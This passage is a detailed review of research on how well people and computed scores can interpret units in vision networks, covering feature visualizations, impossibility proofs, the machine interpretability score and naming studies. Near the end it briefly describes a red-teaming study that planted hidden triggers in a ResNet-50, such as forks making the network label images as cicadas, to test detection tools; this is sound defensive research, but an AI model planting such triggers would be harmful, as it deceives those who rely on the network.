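A value of 1 means the network processes a synthetic cat as much like a photographed cat as it does a second photographed cat. A value of 0 means the network processes the synthetic cat no more like a photographed cat than it does a photographed airplane. For example, if the three correlations in a layer were 0.30, 0.20 and 0.22, $s$ would be 0.2.

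The network has 138 layers and sub-layers, and the researchers estimated that comparing every pair of photographs would take about 1,800 years. They therefore chose ten classes at random, made ten synthetic images for each, and compared a sample of the pairs. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, $s$ was close to 0. It rose in the last third, where some increase was inevitable because both kinds of image end by activating the same class unit. Two other similarity measures gave the same pattern, and *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also reports low similarity for ordinary visualizations in this network.

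Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images. They accept that a good visualization may differ from photographs in simple features, such as edges, but expect it to match photographs in the middle and later layers, which respond to object parts and more complex concepts.

Part of the difference may come from layout. The comparison treats the same feature at two positions as two different activations, so the largest layer has 802,816 values, from 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions. Photographs often show the main object near the centre, while synthetic images tend to repeat a pattern across the whole picture. This could lower the similarity between the two kinds of image even if they contain the same features. The experiments on people average each channel over all positions, so layout matters much less there.

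The network might also process synthetic images differently because they are unfamiliar. To check this, the researchers recomputed the two baselines with photographs from outside ImageNet, including a dataset of objects that belong to none of its classes. Two of these photographs from the same class were still much more similar to each other than a synthetic image was to a photograph, except in the last few layers. However, both photographs were unfamiliar in the same way, whereas the original comparison paired an unfamiliar image with a familiar one. Comparing drawings of cats with photographs of cats would be a closer control.

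### What a visualization can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better visualization method could solve the problem. In their mathematical model, a unit is a function that takes an image with pixel values between 0 and 1 and returns an activation between 0 and 1. They assume a perfect visualization, which shows the images with the highest and lowest possible activations, along with both activation values. The reader can be a person or a program and can use any rule to predict the activation for a new image.

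A reader can always predict the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation and never be wrong by more than half the range. The researchers proved that, for most kinds of function, no rule can guarantee a smaller error. For every function there is another of the same kind with the same visualization, and any reader will be wrong by at least half the range for some image on at least one of the two.

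A case from the proof, with only two pixels, shows why. Suppose that the activation is highest, at 1, when the first pixel is white and the second black, and lowest, at 0, when the colours are reversed. If white is 1 and black is 0, two different units fit this description:

$$f_1(x) = x_1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x) = 1 - x_2.$$

One unit responds only to white in the first pixel, and the other only to black in the second. When both pixels are white, the first unit's activation is 1 and the other's is 0, but the reader can't tell from the visualization which unit they are looking at. The same problem arises with the cow and the grass.

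The table lists what a reader can reliably predict under increasingly strong assumptions about the unit.

| What the reader knows about the function | Exact activation | Activation within a small error | Whether it is closer to the highest or the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimize its average error | No | No | No |
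| It cannot change faster than a known rate | No | No | Only if the rate is low |
| It consists of linear pieces | No | No | No |
| It only rises, or only falls, as pixel values increase | No | No | No |
| It is convex (it never curves downward) | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum of several inputs, plus a constant | No | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum with only one input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
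| It is constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"No" means that a reader could get at least one image wrong, though most predictions may still be correct. Some entries also depend on details of the model. For a weighted sum, a reader can sometimes work out the whole function. Limiting the overall magnitude of the image, as Erhan and colleagues did, instead of limiting each pixel could make this possible more often.

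The functions in the proofs are simple, so a network could easily learn them. It is an open question how often ordinary training produces such misleading cases, and Geirhos and colleagues expect that answering it would require solving major problems in learning theory.

### Why people still do better than chance

The last column of the table resembles the forced choice, yet Borowski and colleagues found that people chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthetic images. Geirhos and colleagues explain in an appendix why this doesn't contradict their proof. The forced choice is easier because the two photographs come from opposite extremes. More importantly, the proof rules out a guarantee that holds for every function of a given kind, but the participants judged only particular units in a trained network, and their way of reading the images may suit those units.

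For every function that a reader predicts correctly, there is another with the same visualization that would mislead them. Geirhos and colleagues add that readers who do well above chance on one function would do well below chance on the other, and that they currently cannot know in advance which one they are looking at. The claim about accuracy is stronger than the theorem, which guarantees only that some image will mislead the reader.

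These misleading counterparts exist as mathematical functions, but a trained network may contain few of them. Suppose that people are right 90% of the time on units that suit their way of reading and 10% of the time on misleading ones. An average of 82% would then mean that nine in ten of the tested units suit their way of reading, because $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. Real units don't fall neatly into two groups, but reliably misleading ones seem to be rare. In the experiment with covered squares, accuracy was clearly below 50% for only one of 18 units.

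The human experiments therefore provide evidence about the typical case, which the proof does not settle. This evidence covers only the kinds of photographs tested, and accuracy with synthetic references was already close to chance at the 95th percentile. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore what a unit might respond to, but not to confirm it.

The theory also suggests that simpler functions should be easier to understand. To test this, the researchers used the human scores for 84 GoogLeNet units from the nine-network study. They took the 20 photographs that activated each unit most, optimized them further, and measured how much the gradient's direction changed from one step to the next. For a perfectly linear unit, it would not change. People tended to score higher on units whose gradient changed direction less in the first few steps (rank correlation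 −0.36, p = 0.001).

The evidence for this link is weak. The correlation shrank when the researchers included all 512 steps, and a second measure, based on how far the optimization deviated from a straight line, did not correlate with the scores (0.02, p = 0.86). The researchers call the result preliminary.

### Different processing as a cause of the gap

The impossibility results can't explain the 10-point gap between photographs and synthetic images in the first experiment, because they also apply to explanations made of top-ranked photographs. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the difference in processing might explain the gap, but they did not test this.

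Participants see only the images, so the network's processing can affect their answers only through what the images show. If the optimization activates a unit through an unusual combination of earlier features, the image may contain shapes and textures that rarely occur in photographs, leaving participants little to match with the query images. But an image can be processed differently from a photograph and still be easy to understand. A line drawing of a cat may activate the early layers quite differently from a photograph, but most people would recognize the cat.

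Photographs lost their lead in the experiment with covered squares, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. If different processing made synthetic images worse explanations in general, photographs should have kept some of their lead. The evidence is weak, because no kind of reference helped much in that experiment.

The path measurements also concern class units, while the experiments that found the gap tested intermediate units. The released answers from the nine-network study would allow a more direct test. For each unit, a researcher could measure how similarly the network processes the synthetic and natural references, then check whether people lose more accuracy with synthetic images when that similarity is low.

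Fel offers a different explanation, that synthetic images look unrealistic and that researchers use them on their own. In the experiment with covered squares, showing synthetic images together with photographs did not raise accuracy, so using them on their own is probably not the main problem. Lack of realism is harder to separate from different processing, because methods that change one tend to change the other.

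The method of Görgün and colleagues, for example, adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of photograph patches that strongly activate the unit. In a small test with covered images, 42 people judged nine inner units of a ResNet-50. They were right 95% of the time with the new images, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older method. If each person judged three units per method, that is 120, 112 and 110 correct answers out of 126, so the new method beat MACO by only eight answers. Its images also look more natural and take information directly from strongly activating photographs, either of which could have helped. The researchers did not use the method of Geirhos and colleagues to measure the similarity of processing.

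The method in *Feature Accentuation* starts from a photograph instead of noise and changes it to increase a unit's activation, while penalizing large departures from the photograph's original activations in an early layer. For class units, the resulting images were closer to photographs of the class, in how the network processed them, than those photographs were to one another.

The method's human test used 50 intermediate units of GoogLeNet, with almost 100 people in each group. Each explanation was for a photograph that activated a unit strongly but differed, in the network's internal representation, from the unit's top-ranked photograph. Participants chose between two image crops that were about equally similar to the photograph being explained, only one of which activated the unit. They were right 50.3% of the time without an explanation, 55.9% with the top-ranked photograph and 58.4%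 with the altered one (p = 0.021 for the difference between the last two). The top-ranked photograph raised accuracy by less than 6 percentage points, partly because the researchers had chosen cases that it was unlikely to explain. No group saw ordinary feature visualizations, so the test can't show whether more natural processing makes a synthetic image easier to understand.

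## Predicting human accuracy from a computed score

To predict people's accuracy on a unit without testing anyone, researchers need a score that a computer can calculate. Zimmermann and colleagues tried two measures on the IMI data, how localized a unit's activation is and how sparsely the unit responds, but neither predicted accuracy reliably. Both depend only on the activations, and a unit that responds to a few photographs, in one small spot of each, may still respond to things that look nothing alike to a person. More successful scores compare the images themselves.

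### A program in place of the participant

Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, had a program take the test. It relies on LPIPS, a measure of how similar two images look. LPIPS passes both images through a network trained to classify photographs, compares the activations in several layers, and weights the differences by learned amounts. For each query image $x$, the program finds the most similar of the nine strongly activating reference images $x_1, \dots, x_9$:

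$$s(x) = \max_{k=1,\dots,9}\, \mathrm{sim}(x, x_k).$$

It chooses the query image with the higher value and ignores the weakly activating references. Taking the maximum suits polysemantic units. If the references show cats and cars, a query image of a car only has to resemble one of the cars.

The group gave the program the same trials that people had judged for ResNet-50 and measured how well it predicted people's choices, including the wrong ones. The area under the curve, which is 0.5 for a measure unrelated to the choices and 1 for one that predicts them perfectly, was at best 0.71 in the early layers and lower in the later ones. No program could reach 1, because people who judge the same trial sometimes disagree. LPIPS may do worse on later layers because it compares fairly local patterns, while units in those layers more often respond to whole objects.

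A program can also run the test at many levels of difficulty, whereas testing people would require a new group for each level. Klindt and colleagues did this with an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their program compared images by average colour, LPIPS or class label. They made the task harder by drawing the images from progressively narrower ranges of activations, down to the 45th to 55th percentiles. With all three methods, the program's accuracy fell as the range narrowed.

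According to the plot's caption, Klindt and colleagues drew the references in this simulation from the same narrowed range as the query images, whereas the human experiment with milder photographs kept the references at the extremes. The decline therefore can't come only from using extreme images to explain moderate activations. It could still come from the shrinking difference between the query images, because within a narrow band even the strongest and weakest photographs activate the unit almost equally. The group had compared the program with people only on ImageNet photographs, so there are no human results to compare with this curve.

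The curve also depends on the unit researchers choose. Klindt and colleagues grouped photographs that produced similar activations across the whole layer, and treated each group's average pattern as a direction that combines many neurons. The program predicted responses along these directions better than single-neuron responses at every level of difficulty, especially when it compared colours. Part of the trouble with milder photographs may therefore come from studying neurons one at a time.

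On the easiest trials, the program often got every answer right, so there were no differences between units to study. The group therefore also computed an interpretability index, the average similarity among the five images that activate a unit most. The index requires no query images, but it only measures how much the top images look alike. If they all show dogs, the index will be high even if the unit doesn't respond to most other dogs.

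### How the machine interpretability score works

In 2024, Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the machine interpretability score, or MIS, which uses both groups of reference images. The first step is to measure how similar a query image $q$ is, on average, to a set $E$ of $K = 9$ references:

$$s(q, E) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{e \in E} f(q, e).$$

The similarity $f$ comes from DreamSim, which represents each image as a list of numbers taken from several large vision networks. These networks were adjusted to match people's judgements of which images look alike. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

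Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the strongly and weakly activating references, and $q^+$ and $q^-$ the strongly and weakly activating query images. For each query image, the program subtracts its similarity to the weak references from its similarity to the strong ones:

$$\Delta_+ = s(q^+, E^+) - s(q^+, E^-), \qquad \Delta_- = s(q^-, E^+) - s(q^-, E^-).$$

The correct photograph is the better match if $\Delta_+$ is larger than $\Delta_-$. The program converts the difference between them into a probability of choosing correctly, using the sigmoid function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at $t = 0$. The score is the average over $N = 20$ tasks, constructed in the same way as the human ones:

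$$p = \sigma\big(\alpha\,(\Delta_+ - \Delta_-)\big), \qquad \mathrm{MIS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i.$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how far the scores spread from 50%. The researchers set it to 0.16 by matching the range of human scores on a random 5% of the annotated units, or about 38 units. It is the only number they fitted to the human answers, so the score is unlikely to just reproduce quirks of the dataset.

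The formula as printed can't produce the published scores. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ is at most 4, and with $\alpha = 0.16$ no unit could score above $\sigma(0.64) \approx 0.65$. Yet the easiest units in the paper average 0.99. An earlier version, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024), has the same formula and constant.

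Dividing by 0.16 instead of multiplying removes the contradiction, because a score of 0.99 then requires a difference of only 0.74. The researchers probably divided, although similarities on a much larger scale would also remove the contradiction.

The table works through three tasks for an imaginary unit that responds to feathers.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct photograph, similarity to strong references | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
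| Correct photograph, similarity to weak references | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Other photograph, similarity to strong references | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Other photograph, similarity to weak references | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| $\Delta_+ - \Delta_-$ | 0.25 | 0.46 | −0.06 |
| Probability, dividing by 0.16 | 83% | 95% | 41% |
| Probability, multiplying by 0.16 | 51% | 52% | 50% |

With division, the unit's score is 73%. With multiplication, it is 51%, and almost any other unit would score about the same.

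In Task 3, the incorrect photograph matches the strong references slightly better, so a program that had to choose would be wrong. A person's wrong answer would count as zero, but the computed score counts this task as 41%. The score is therefore the average confidence in the correct answer rather than the share of correct choices, which would be two out of three here. The constant $\alpha$ doesn't affect which photograph matches better.

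Cosine similarity also gives the calculation a simple geometric form. Let $u(q)$ be the list of numbers for the image $q$, scaled to length 1, and let $m^+$ and $m^-$ be the averages of the scaled lists for the strong and weak references. Then

$$\Delta_+ - \Delta_- = \big(u(q^+) - u(q^-)\big)\cdot\big(m^+ - m^-\big).$$

The program in effect draws an arrow from the average weak reference to the average strong one and checks which query image lies further along it. Because the weak references set one end of the arrow, a unit can score well even if its strong references have little in common, just as a person can succeed by elimination. For a polysemantic unit that responds to cats and cars, the average strong reference lies somewhere between the two. The method still works if both kinds of image are far from the weak references, but averaging discards the detail that Klindt and colleagues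 kept by taking the maximum.

One graphics processor can score all the units in a network in less than an hour on average. The researchers scored more than 70 million units in 835 networks in about 1,000 hours. The human study cost about $16 per unit, and at that rate, testing the same units with people would have cost more than $1 billion.

### Agreement across networks

To validate the score, Zimmermann and colleagues compared it with the human answers for photographs in IMI. They averaged the computed and human scores over the units in each experimental condition. The Pearson correlation between these averages was 0.98, where 1 means the points lie on a rising straight line, and the rank correlation was 0.94.

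The nine networks in the human study supplied 14 conditions because two of them appeared in several settings. The paper doesn't name these settings, but they are almost certainly the harder levels for ResNet-50 and Clip ResNet-50. The study tested photographs in no other additional settings, and the plot of the 14 conditions extends down to about 60%, whereas the average machine scores of all 835 networks lie between about 80% and 91% with easy query images. However, three harder levels for each of the two networks would bring the total to 15 conditions, so the researchers may have left one out.

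Including harder levels makes a high correlation much easier to reach. Suppose that the nine easy conditions differ from each other by about 3 points on both scores, and that the five harder ones lie 18 points lower on both but also differ by about 3 points. Even if the two scores were completely unrelated within each group, the correlation over all 14 conditions would be

$$\frac{\frac{9}{14}\cdot\frac{5}{14}\cdot 18^2}{\frac{9}{14}\cdot\frac{5}{14}\cdot 18^2 + 3^2} \approx 0.89.$$

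The 0.98 figure is therefore weak evidence that the score can rank networks, since the networks' averages on the easy task differ little. It is better evidence that the score, like human accuracy, falls when the query images become less extreme.

The researchers repeated the validation with two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS. DISTS combines similarity of structure with similarity of texture.

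| Similarity measure | Networks it uses | Correlation across conditions | Correlation across units |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | AlexNet | 0.98 | about 0.5 |
| DISTS | VGG16 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | several recent networks | 0.98 | 0.80 |

All three measures predict average human accuracy equally well, but they differ greatly in how well they predict accuracy on single units. A score with a correlation of 0.5 explains 25% of the variation in human accuracy between units, while one with a correlation of 0.8 explains 64%. A score can therefore correlate highly with human accuracy on averages and still be a mediocre predictor for each unit. Averaging cancels out errors on individual units, and the difference between easy and hard conditions is large enough for any of these measures to detect.

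### Agreement unit by unit

Each unit's human score comes from about 30 answers, so even a perfect prediction of people's true accuracy would not match the scores exactly. To find the highest correlation that noise allows, Zimmermann and colleagues treated each unit's human score as its true accuracy, simulated 30 answers for each unit, and repeated this 1,000 times. This gave a noise ceiling of 0.82.

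According to the appendix, the last step was to correlate the simulated answers with the machine score. That can't have produced the 0.82, because extra noise should lower the correlation from 0.80. The 0.82 presumably comes from correlating the simulated scores with the original human ones.

A direct calculation gives a similar ceiling. If true accuracies have a mean of $\bar p$ and a standard deviation of $\tau$ between units, and each unit has $n$ answers, the highest expected correlation is

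$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \big(\bar p(1-\bar p) - \tau^2\big)/n}}.$$

With a mean accuracy of 80%, a standard deviation of 10 points and 30 answers, the ceiling on the correlation is 0.82. DreamSim's 0.80 is so close to this ceiling that it is hardly possible to tell from IMI whether another score is better. The researchers say that testing improvements might require more human answers.

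Zimmermann and colleagues also show eight units for which the machine score was too high or too low. Five of them come from DenseNet-201, but the paper doesn't explain why. Because there were so few answers per unit, some of the errors may be in the human scores.

It is unclear whether the figure of 0.80 also depends on mixing difficulty levels. The paper describes the plot as showing every unit in IMI, but doesn't say whether units that people judged at several levels appear more than once. If they do, the correlation within one level could be noticeably lower. For example, suppose both scores vary by 12 points between units and correlate at 0.70 within each level. Adding harder levels where both scores are 18 points lower, in the same proportion as before, would raise the overall correlation to 0.80. The ceiling would also change, because the mixed scores would vary more. Separate correlations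 for each level would show whether mixing matters, and they can be computed from the released answers.

### The easiest and hardest units

A stronger check is to make the predictions before collecting the human answers. Zimmermann and colleagues searched GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 for units that people had not yet judged, and from each network took the 42 with the highest machine scores and the 42 with the lowest. The high-scoring units averaged 99% in both networks, while the low-scoring units averaged 63% in GoogLeNet and 59% in ResNet-50.

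The researchers then recruited 236 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave them the usual test, with photographs as references and extreme query images. In both networks, people did significantly worse on the hardest units than on the randomly chosen units in IMI, and significantly better on the easiest ones. The human averages were also close to the predicted ones, which is a stronger result than getting the order of the units right, because fewer scores would predict the level of accuracy as well.

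Across the new units, the correlation between machine and human scores was 0.85. Choosing units from the two ends of the ranking raised this number. If the score separated the two groups but gave no information about the order within them, a correlation of 0.85 would require the groups' average human scores to differ by about 3.2 times the variation within each group. With 10 points of variation, that is 32 points, roughly the difference the machine scores predicted. So the experiment shows that the score can pick out very easy and very hard units, but it is weaker evidence of how well the score orders the many units in between.

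This experiment is more accurately called a successful prediction than a causal intervention, the term Zimmermann and colleagues use, because they chose units by their score but didn't change the units. People and the program could both do well on the same units because of image similarity or because of something correlated with it, such as how familiar the pictured objects are.

### The missing test for synthetic images

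All of these results are for natural exemplars. For synthetic images, the paper reports a correlation of 0.95 between average machine and human scores, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The researchers reused the value of $\alpha$ from the photographs without tuning anything. They don't report a correlation across single units, which readers would need to know whether a particular feature visualization is readable.

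The correlation between condition averages can't substitute for the correlation across individual units. For photographs, LPIPS reached 0.98 across conditions but only about 0.5 across units, and the same could be true of DreamSim for synthetic images. The averages may also include a harder condition. People judged synthetic images from seven networks with easy query images, but seven values without ties can give a rank correlation of 0.86 or 0.89 and nothing in between, so the plot must contain at least one more point. It is probably ResNet-50 with less extreme query images, where people were close to chance, and a point that low could raise the correlation considerably.

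The correlation would probably be weaker for single units than with photographs, for two reasons. DreamSim would have to compare photographs with images full of repeated patterns and unnatural colours, and nobody has shown that it judges such pairs as people do. Human scores are also noisier when accuracy is closer to 50%. If average accuracy drops from 80% to 65%, while the spread stays at 10 points with 30 answers per unit, the ceiling on the correlation falls from 0.82 to 0.76. IMI contains the synthetic images and people's answers for each unit, so the correlation could be computed without another experiment.

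Until then, a high machine score for a unit mainly predicts that people will do well with photographs as references. It is only a limited guide to how well they will do with the unit's feature visualization, because people's scores for the two kinds of reference are at best moderately correlated, and in ResNet-50 hardly at all.

### Scores for less extreme photographs

Zimmermann and colleagues also recomputed the score for all 835 networks with query images from the 2nd and 98th percentiles, which makes the task slightly harder than the medium level in the human study. Every network's average fell below 80%, roughly the lowest average with easy query images. Among the nine networks that people had judged, GoogLeNet still had the highest average, and ConvNeXt and the two vision transformers still had the lowest.

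No human answers exist at these percentiles, where the perceptual model with bell-curve activations predicts about 71% accuracy for ResNet-50. Testing people would check this prediction and show whether the machine score remains accurate for single units when the query images are milder. The machine and human scores could fall together on average even if they were low for different units.

Researchers could also use the same program to find a lower limit on the best accuracy anyone could reach, which the human study lacks. They would count how often $\Delta_+$ exceeds $\Delta_-$ instead of averaging probabilities.

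### What high scores reward

In almost all of the 835 networks, the best units score about 95%. The differences between network averages come mostly from the lower-scoring units. In the networks whose units vary most, the scores form two clusters, one of them just above 50%. These networks seem to contain a group of units whose top-ranked photographs have no common theme that DreamSim can detect. A network's average therefore depends heavily on how many such units it has, and a low average doesn't mean that all its units are somewhat harder to read.

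With so many units, the researchers could also detect patterns that would be hard to see with 84 units per network. Scores tend to fall over the first fifth of a network's layers, then rise steadily until the last tenth, where they fall again. Wider layers have somewhat higher scores, as superposition would predict, but width may also be correlated with other properties, such as depth.

Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet to see how the score changes during training. The average score was above 50% even before training, apparently because many units in an untrained network respond to colour. It jumped to about 93% after one pass, then declined while the network became better at classifying photographs. The researchers suggest that the network learns simple features such as colours and shapes early on and later replaces them with more complex ones.

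People would probably do well on colour units too, so the high early scores may predict human accuracy correctly. But a high score doesn't mean that we understand how the network classifies images. A network that has seen the training photographs only once can score highly because its units prefer blue or green images. A unit gets a high score when the images at one extreme of its activation look alike and differ from those at the other, whether or not the feature matters for the network's decisions.

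The researchers hope to train future networks to score well, which would require a differentiable version of the score. They warn that the resulting networks could score very well but still be hard for people to understand. For example, a network might learn units whose top-ranked photographs share a colour but whose responses to ordinary photographs follow no visible rule.

### Newer scores

Researchers can use a computed score to test whether sparse autoencoders produce features that are easier to understand than a network's own units. Zimmermann and colleagues found no clear benefit in a GoogLeNet layer whose units already averaged 91%. In a ResNet-50 layer whose units averaged 85%, the features reached up to 92%. These percentages are all computed, and the score's accuracy for such features has not been tested on people.

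In *AutoPsych*, Issa, Liu and Klindt (2026) propose a different task for the same purpose, an odd-one-out test in which a program using DreamSim or LPIPS, instead of a human participant, picks the image that doesn't belong with the others. The test measures how consistent the images that most activate a unit or feature look, much like the interpretability index of Klindt and colleagues. A second version compares images across units to estimate how many distinct concepts a set of features covers. This addresses a weakness of MIS, which could give an excellent score to each of a thousand features that all respond to blue sky.

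The argument for trusting AutoPsych is that its similarity measures already imitate human judgements. Issa and colleagues report no new human answers in their conference abstract. LPIPS was also meant to match human perception, but it predicted people's accuracy on single units much less well than DreamSim did, which is a reason for caution.

In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) use CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They collect the images that most activate a unit and crop each one to the region that contributed to the activation. CLIP converts each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the unit. SemanticLens uses these representations to compute separate scores for clarity (how coherent the examples are), polysemanticity and redundancy.

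Photographs show several features at once, and shared backgrounds can make them look alike. Cropping could help because it removes much of that background. A separate score for polysemanticity also helps distinguish a unit that responds to both cats and cars from one whose images have no theme. But these scores describe a unit's strongest examples and don't directly estimate how often people would choose correctly between two new photographs. They need their own validation before they can replace the forced-choice task.

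Colin and colleagues still rely on people to measure how predictable a feature is, and use these measurements to study whether vision networks become easier to interpret when they represent image similarity more as people do. MIS is based on a different assumption, that a similarity measure close to human judgement can predict people's accuracy regardless of what the network being explained was trained to do.

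## Naming what a synthetic image shows

In a forced-choice task, a participant can pick the right photograph without being able to say what the synthetic images show. In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) asked people to name what they saw, without giving them options. The thesis, from EPFL in Switzerland and the Kreiman Lab at Harvard Medical School, also proposes a combined score for how interpretable a unit is.

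### Ten units and five kinds of image

The units are ten of the 2,560 channels in the last convolutional block of CLIP RN50x4, a convolutional version of the image-and-text network CLIP. Bocini chose units that each respond very selectively to one concept: Donald Trump, the Arabic alphabet, puppies, sailboats, fire, Australia, droplets, raised hands, mushrooms or fashion models. They are probably much easier to name than a typical unit. Activation here is the largest value in the channel's grid, whereas the forced-choice experiments use the mean.

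For each concept, Bocini collected photographs from the web and altered them by adding random noise, shuffling parts of the picture, or making small adversarial changes. Including the unaltered photographs, there were four kinds of image.

The fifth kind is synthetic images, which Bocini made with DeepDream, a gradient-ascent method that Google researchers published in 2015. It starts from a plain grey image, noise or another simple pattern and takes 2,000 steps at each of four sizes, from 72 by 72 pixels up to 288 by 288. DeepDream shifts the image by up to 4 pixels every fourth step, whereas the program in the main forced-choice experiments transformed the image at every step, so DeepDream does less to suppress noise.

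Bocini recruited 110 people on the platform Prolific, with 20 to 30 for each image condition. They looked at each image for at least three seconds and typed two nouns, only one of which had to be correct. Strict scoring accepts only the exact label, while lenient scoring also accepts listed synonyms, small misspellings and answers that contain the label or form part of it.

The thesis describes the question in two ways. In the overview, people name the main object, person or text in the image. In the appendix, they say whether the image contains a named concept, but naming the concept would give the answer away. The overview's version fits the two text boxes and the published answers better.

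### What people recognized

People recognized 95% of the clean photographs under lenient scoring and 90% under strict scoring. Accuracy fell as the images became more corrupted. Bocini plots the overall rate for DeepDream images without stating the number, but gives figures for the Trump unit. People recognized Trump in 64% to 66% of the noisy, shuffled and adversarially altered photographs, and in none of the DeepDream images.

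Participants agreed with each other much less about DeepDream images (0.21) than about clean photographs (0.79) or adversarially altered ones (0.80). Bocini doesn't define this agreement measure precisely, but it probably compares the words people used or corrects for chance. It can't simply be the share of pairs whose answers were both right or both wrong, because two people with the same accuracy would agree that way at least half the time by chance.

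The sailboat unit did better than the Trump unit. Bocini gives three sample answers for one of its DeepDream images. "Vessel" and "sails" are correct under lenient scoring, while "abstract patterns" is wrong. For a clean photograph, "sailing boat" is correct under both strict and lenient scoring, "yacht" only under lenient scoring, and "water" under neither. These answers only illustrate the scoring, so they don't give a recognition rate, but they show that at least some people saw a boat in a DeepDream image.

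In three examples, altering the photograph reduced the same unit's activation to 38%, 14% and 9% of its value for the clean photograph, but people still recognized the boat. By contrast, DeepDream images of the Trump unit produced the highest activations, and nobody recognized them.

Bocini suggests that a unit with unrecognizable DeepDream images responds to tricks in the pixels instead of meaningful content, but that doesn't follow for photographs. The Trump unit separates photographs of Trump from other photographs almost perfectly, with means more than eight standard deviations apart, even though its DeepDream images explain that behaviour poorly.

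The naming test used only the DeepDream images, so the results do not show that people would fail to name ordinary feature visualizations. Bocini also made one image per unit with Lucid, a software library that implements the method of Olah and colleagues, and describes these images as easier for people to interpret.

### Why naming is harder than choosing

Someone who has no idea what an image shows will be right half the time with two options, but almost never when asked to name it. The knowing-or-guessing model extends to any number of options $m$, with $k$ again the share of trials in which the participant knows the answer:

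$$p = k + \frac{1-k}{m}.$$

The 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured with synthetic images corresponds to $k = 0.64$. With the same $k$, people would score 69% with eight options and 64% with free naming, where $m$ is effectively unlimited. A score below 50% in a naming test can therefore reflect real understanding.

Naming also requires a word for what the image shows, whereas a participant in a forced choice can match a texture or a curve to a photograph without one. If a unit responds to the texture of dog fur, someone who sees the texture clearly may still write "carpet" or "pattern" and score zero. Even a correct name doesn't show that the person could predict the unit's response to a new photograph, because someone can name a sailboat without knowing which sailboats activate the unit most.

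Even when a feature has an everyday name, people may describe it with a different word. In Bocini's study, the four concepts with the lowest recognition scores were puppies, the Arabic alphabet, Australia and fashion models. A person asked for the main object might well write "dog", "writing", "kangaroo" or "woman", and lenient scoring accepts such answers only if the synonym list includes them. The low scores may therefore partly reflect mismatched labels. The 95% score for clean photographs counts against this explanation, unless control photographs of other objects raised that average.

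### The same images under different questions

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, give the clearest evidence that the result depends on the question people are asked. They recorded from neurons in monkeys' visual cortex, including "face neurons", which respond more to faces than to other objects. An algorithm repeatedly adjusted synthetic images to make each neuron fire more strongly. They then showed people 39 images made for face neurons and 47 made for other neurons, and asked about them in several ways.

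| Question | Images for face neurons | Images for other neurons | Photographs of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe in one word: share who wrote "face" | 4% | 2% | 7% |
| Choose among five categories: share who chose "face" when it was offered | 44% | 27% | 97% |
| Is there a face? Share who answered yes | 19% | 11% | 94% |
| Rate how face-like the image is, from 1 to 5 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.9 |

The label "face" could therefore score 4%, 19% or 44% for the face-neuron images, depending on the question. The first row also shows that exact matching can be misleading. People wrote "face" for only 7% of real photographs of faces, because they preferred words such as "woman", "man" and "girl". The most common word for the face-neuron images was "monkey", at 14%, compared with 3% for the other synthetic images. Some people who wrote it may have seen a monkey's face.

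Bardon and colleagues also ran a test without words, in which people chose which of two photographs looked more like the synthetic image. When one photograph showed a face, people chose it 68% of the time for face-neuron images and 56% of the time for the others. So the images carried some information about faces that barely showed up in one-word answers. The group concludes that face neurons respond to visual features that often occur in faces, not to the concept of a face.

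The method didn't cause most of the low scores. When Bardon and colleagues used the same image generator to imitate photographs of faces, people answered yes to the question about a face for 84% of the imitations. But each image appeared for only a fifth of a second, and the neurons belonged to monkeys, so the percentages themselves don't apply to units in a network.

### Choosing the name from a list

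A test in which people pick a description from a list falls between free naming and the usual forced choice. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used one in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, after planting 12 hidden triggers in a ResNet-50. One trigger made the network tend to label a photograph containing a fork as a cicada. The researchers knew the right answers because they had chosen the triggers, which is rarely possible for a unit that formed during ordinary training.

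For each method of making synthetic images, 100 people saw ten images per trigger and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5%. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gives 49% as the best average accuracy for any single method. On the guessing model, this is equivalent to about 71% with two options. An entry in the 2024 competition that trained an image generator to produce the triggers beat that record.

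Feature visualizations built from waves, as in the forced-choice experiments, were among the least successful in 2023. When a small network generated the image instead, visualizations of the output unit were among the most successful. How a program builds an image can therefore greatly affect whether people recognize what it shows.

Accuracy may also be low here because the image that most activates the cicada unit shows a cicada and no fork. In that case, people would name the image correctly but still miss the trigger.

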